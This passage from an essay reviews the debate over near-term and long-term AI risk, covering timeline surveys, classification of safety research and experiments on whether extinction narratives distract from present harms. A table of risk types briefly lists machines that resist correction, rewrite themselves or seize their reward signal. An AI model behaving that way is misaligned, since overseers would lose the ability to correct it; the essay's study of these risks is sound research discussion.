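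The fellows were right about the first ten years, which ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence. But their survey question offered only four broad answers, so it couldn't show how confident they were. Early in 2017 Walsh asked researchers by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that a computer could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than superintelligence. He asked readers of a news website the same question, and compared the answers with those of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents. These are the median answers.

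| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| 101 robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of the news website | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–2013 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom's dates may be early because 72 of their respondents came from a conference on general AI, where people tend to be optimistic about it. Walsh drew his AI researchers from two ordinary conferences, including AAAI's January 2015 meeting, during which Dietterich and Horvitz published their post.

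Judging by the middle column, people who had papers at that meeting would mostly have agreed that human-level AI was far off. But the typical respondent also saw a one-in-ten chance of it by 2035. Anyone who takes Russell's asteroid analogy seriously should plan around the first column, but the debate of 2015 and 2016 was almost entirely about the middle one.

### Near-term and long-term as categories

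The debate settled into something like two camps. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, described "presentists", who favor attention to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who favor attention to radically more powerful AI. A year later Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote of "two seemingly separate communities" and wanted to connect them.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the two labels were part of the trouble. Carina Prunkl was a philosopher at Oxford and Jess Whittlestone a researcher at Cambridge. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" for at least four different things:

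- *capabilities*: whether the concern is about existing AI or something much more advanced
- *impacts*: whether the effects come soon or last far into the future
- *certainty*: how well people understand the problem
- *extremity*: how bad it could be

All four are matters of degree, and a problem can be near on one and far on another. The October essay's example of an unintelligent system in control of weapons involves near-term capabilities but extreme consequences, so neither label fits. Unemployment, which the essay listed under both, requires only current technology but could shape society for generations.

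Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that problems of this kind, with modest technology and lasting effects, had been neglected because neither side of the debate took them up. They also cited Etzioni and Bostrom as an example of people talking past each other. The two really disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem now and whether such work could achieve anything, though they seemed to be disagreeing about dates. Much the same is true of the dispute between Dietterich and Horvitz and their critics on LessWrong.

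Two years later, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) took this further, arguing that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. This would make near-term work more valuable for the long term, but in a different way from absorption. For example, a society that argues less bitterly may handle a nuclear crisis better without learning anything about how to correct a superintelligence.

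There is also an argument for leaving superintelligence aside, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, an AI catastrophe needs human failings, such as careless design or badly chosen instructions, and people have good reasons to correct those anyway, so there is little need to spend much on superintelligence in particular. A funder could easily draw this conclusion from the October essay, although Dietterich and Horvitz did not.

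Swoboda and colleagues reject the last step. Finding out which failings matter most in a catastrophe requires studying how the catastrophe would happen. And if every possible mistake counts as a human failing, the argument becomes true but useless, since it amounts to advice to avoid mistakes.

### What safety researchers publish

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on which problems entered mainstream venues. On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment. They added papers by following citations from eleven influential works, including *Concrete Problems*, for a total of 2,783 candidates. After screening these, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk.

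| Rank | Type of risk | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most papers) | Noise and outliers | Classifiers that fail on corrupted or unusual inputs |
| 2 | Lack of monitoring | Explaining what a neural network is doing |
| 3 | System misspecification | Wrong requirements, or models that are slow to update |
| 4 | Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from what people prefer |
| 5 | Unsafe exploration | Robots that do damage while they learn |
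| 6 | Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that someone has tampered with |
| 7 | Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| 8 (fewest papers) | Undesirable behaviour | Machines that resist correction, rewrite themselves or seize their own reward signal |

Ranked by size, the groups roughly follow the order Dietterich and Horvitz had asked for. The largest covers systems that encounter unexpected inputs. The smallest is closest to Bostrom's argument and includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, and they worry that a focus on extinction discourages researchers who would otherwise contribute.

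The method makes this look more like deflection than it is. A search for "robust" is bound to find many papers on noisy data, some by people who never thought of themselves as working on safety. The two researchers also left out most unreviewed papers and all forum discussions, and much of the work on loss of control appeared there or inside companies. Long-term subjects also appear elsewhere in the table, such as work in the fourth group on systems that develop their own goals during training.

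The survey still refutes the strongest version of the claim that the arguments were deflected. In January 2015 the LessWrong poster could say that nobody in mainstream academia worked on controlling superintelligence. By 2023, papers on correctable and self-modifying agents had reached the reviewed literature, or were influential enough for a review of that literature to include them. They were a small part of a field that had grown steadily since 2016.

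The table can't show whether methods developed for one kind of problem were later used on the other. In the clearest case, a method that came out of long-term worries became part of ordinary products, which is the opposite of the direction Dietterich and Horvitz's approach would suggest. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. Several of the researchers were working on this because they worried about much more capable systems. Companies later used the same technique to make language models follow instructions, and a paper on that use is one of the most cited in the fourth group.

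Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later helped found Anthropic. So worry about superintelligence entered the mainstream, but largely through companies and people who already held it. There is much less evidence of engineers who started with bugs or cyberattacks and later worked on superintelligence.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

Since 2023 the complaint about distraction has come mostly from the other side, who say that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased, intrusive or error-prone AI already in use. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, criticized them for pushing the question aside.

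Swoboda and colleagues broke the complaint into steps and found most of them unsupported. The success of ChatGPT explains the rise in generative AI investment, which grew about eightfold to $25.2 billion, better than talk of doom does. Politicians also kept dealing with present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so readers may want to check the steps themselves.

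Newsom's choice is slight evidence for deflection, since he acted on the nearer problem and vetoed a bill on the more distant one. He gave other reasons for the veto, including the burden on Californian companies and the dangers of smaller models. In 2025 he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks from advanced models.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence. In three online experiments in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi showed people five news headlines with short opening texts about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in subject. The experiments had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second.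 The table shows how much higher or lower the extinction group rated each item than the control group did.

| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
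| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. The one result that suggests distraction, −0.42, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about everything. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

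That is good evidence about what members of the public feel shortly after reading some headlines, but it tells us little about institutions. A person can rate two dangers at nine out of ten without giving anything up, whereas a funder with ten grants to award can't give all ten to each. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

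Another problem with using Hoes and Gilardi's study to judge Dietterich and Horvitz is that it tested the opposite effect. The worry about the two men is that talk of bugs and cyberattacks makes people less concerned about loss of control. The experiments could still help to test this, because one of the three groups read only about present harms. For the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi chart that group's ratings of existential risks beside the control group's, but the article's text doesn't include an estimate of the difference. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate it.

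A study by a campaign group is relevant to this question but does not answer it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children were the most effective at mobilising them, and messages about extinction were the least effective in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to prevent catastrophes, but they recommend campaigning on everyday harms. They expect people angry about chatbots and lost jobs to demand rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

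This is absorption as a political strategy, and it closely resembles the bet LessWrong's defenders of Dietterich and Horvitz made about research. It could fail in the same way. Voters might lose interest once they get a law on chatbots for children, just as a funder might pay for more reliable cars and consider the matter closed. The researchers measured which messages move people, but not whether hearing about jobs makes people care less about extinction.

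The ratings that Hoes and Gilardi charted seem to be the only published experimental evidence on that question, and no published experiment seems to have tested the people who mattered most to the AAAI leaders' appeal. A researcher could test them by giving grant reviewers the same set of proposals, having half the reviewers first read an essay that prioritizes near-term problems, and comparing how much money each group assigns to work on loss of control.
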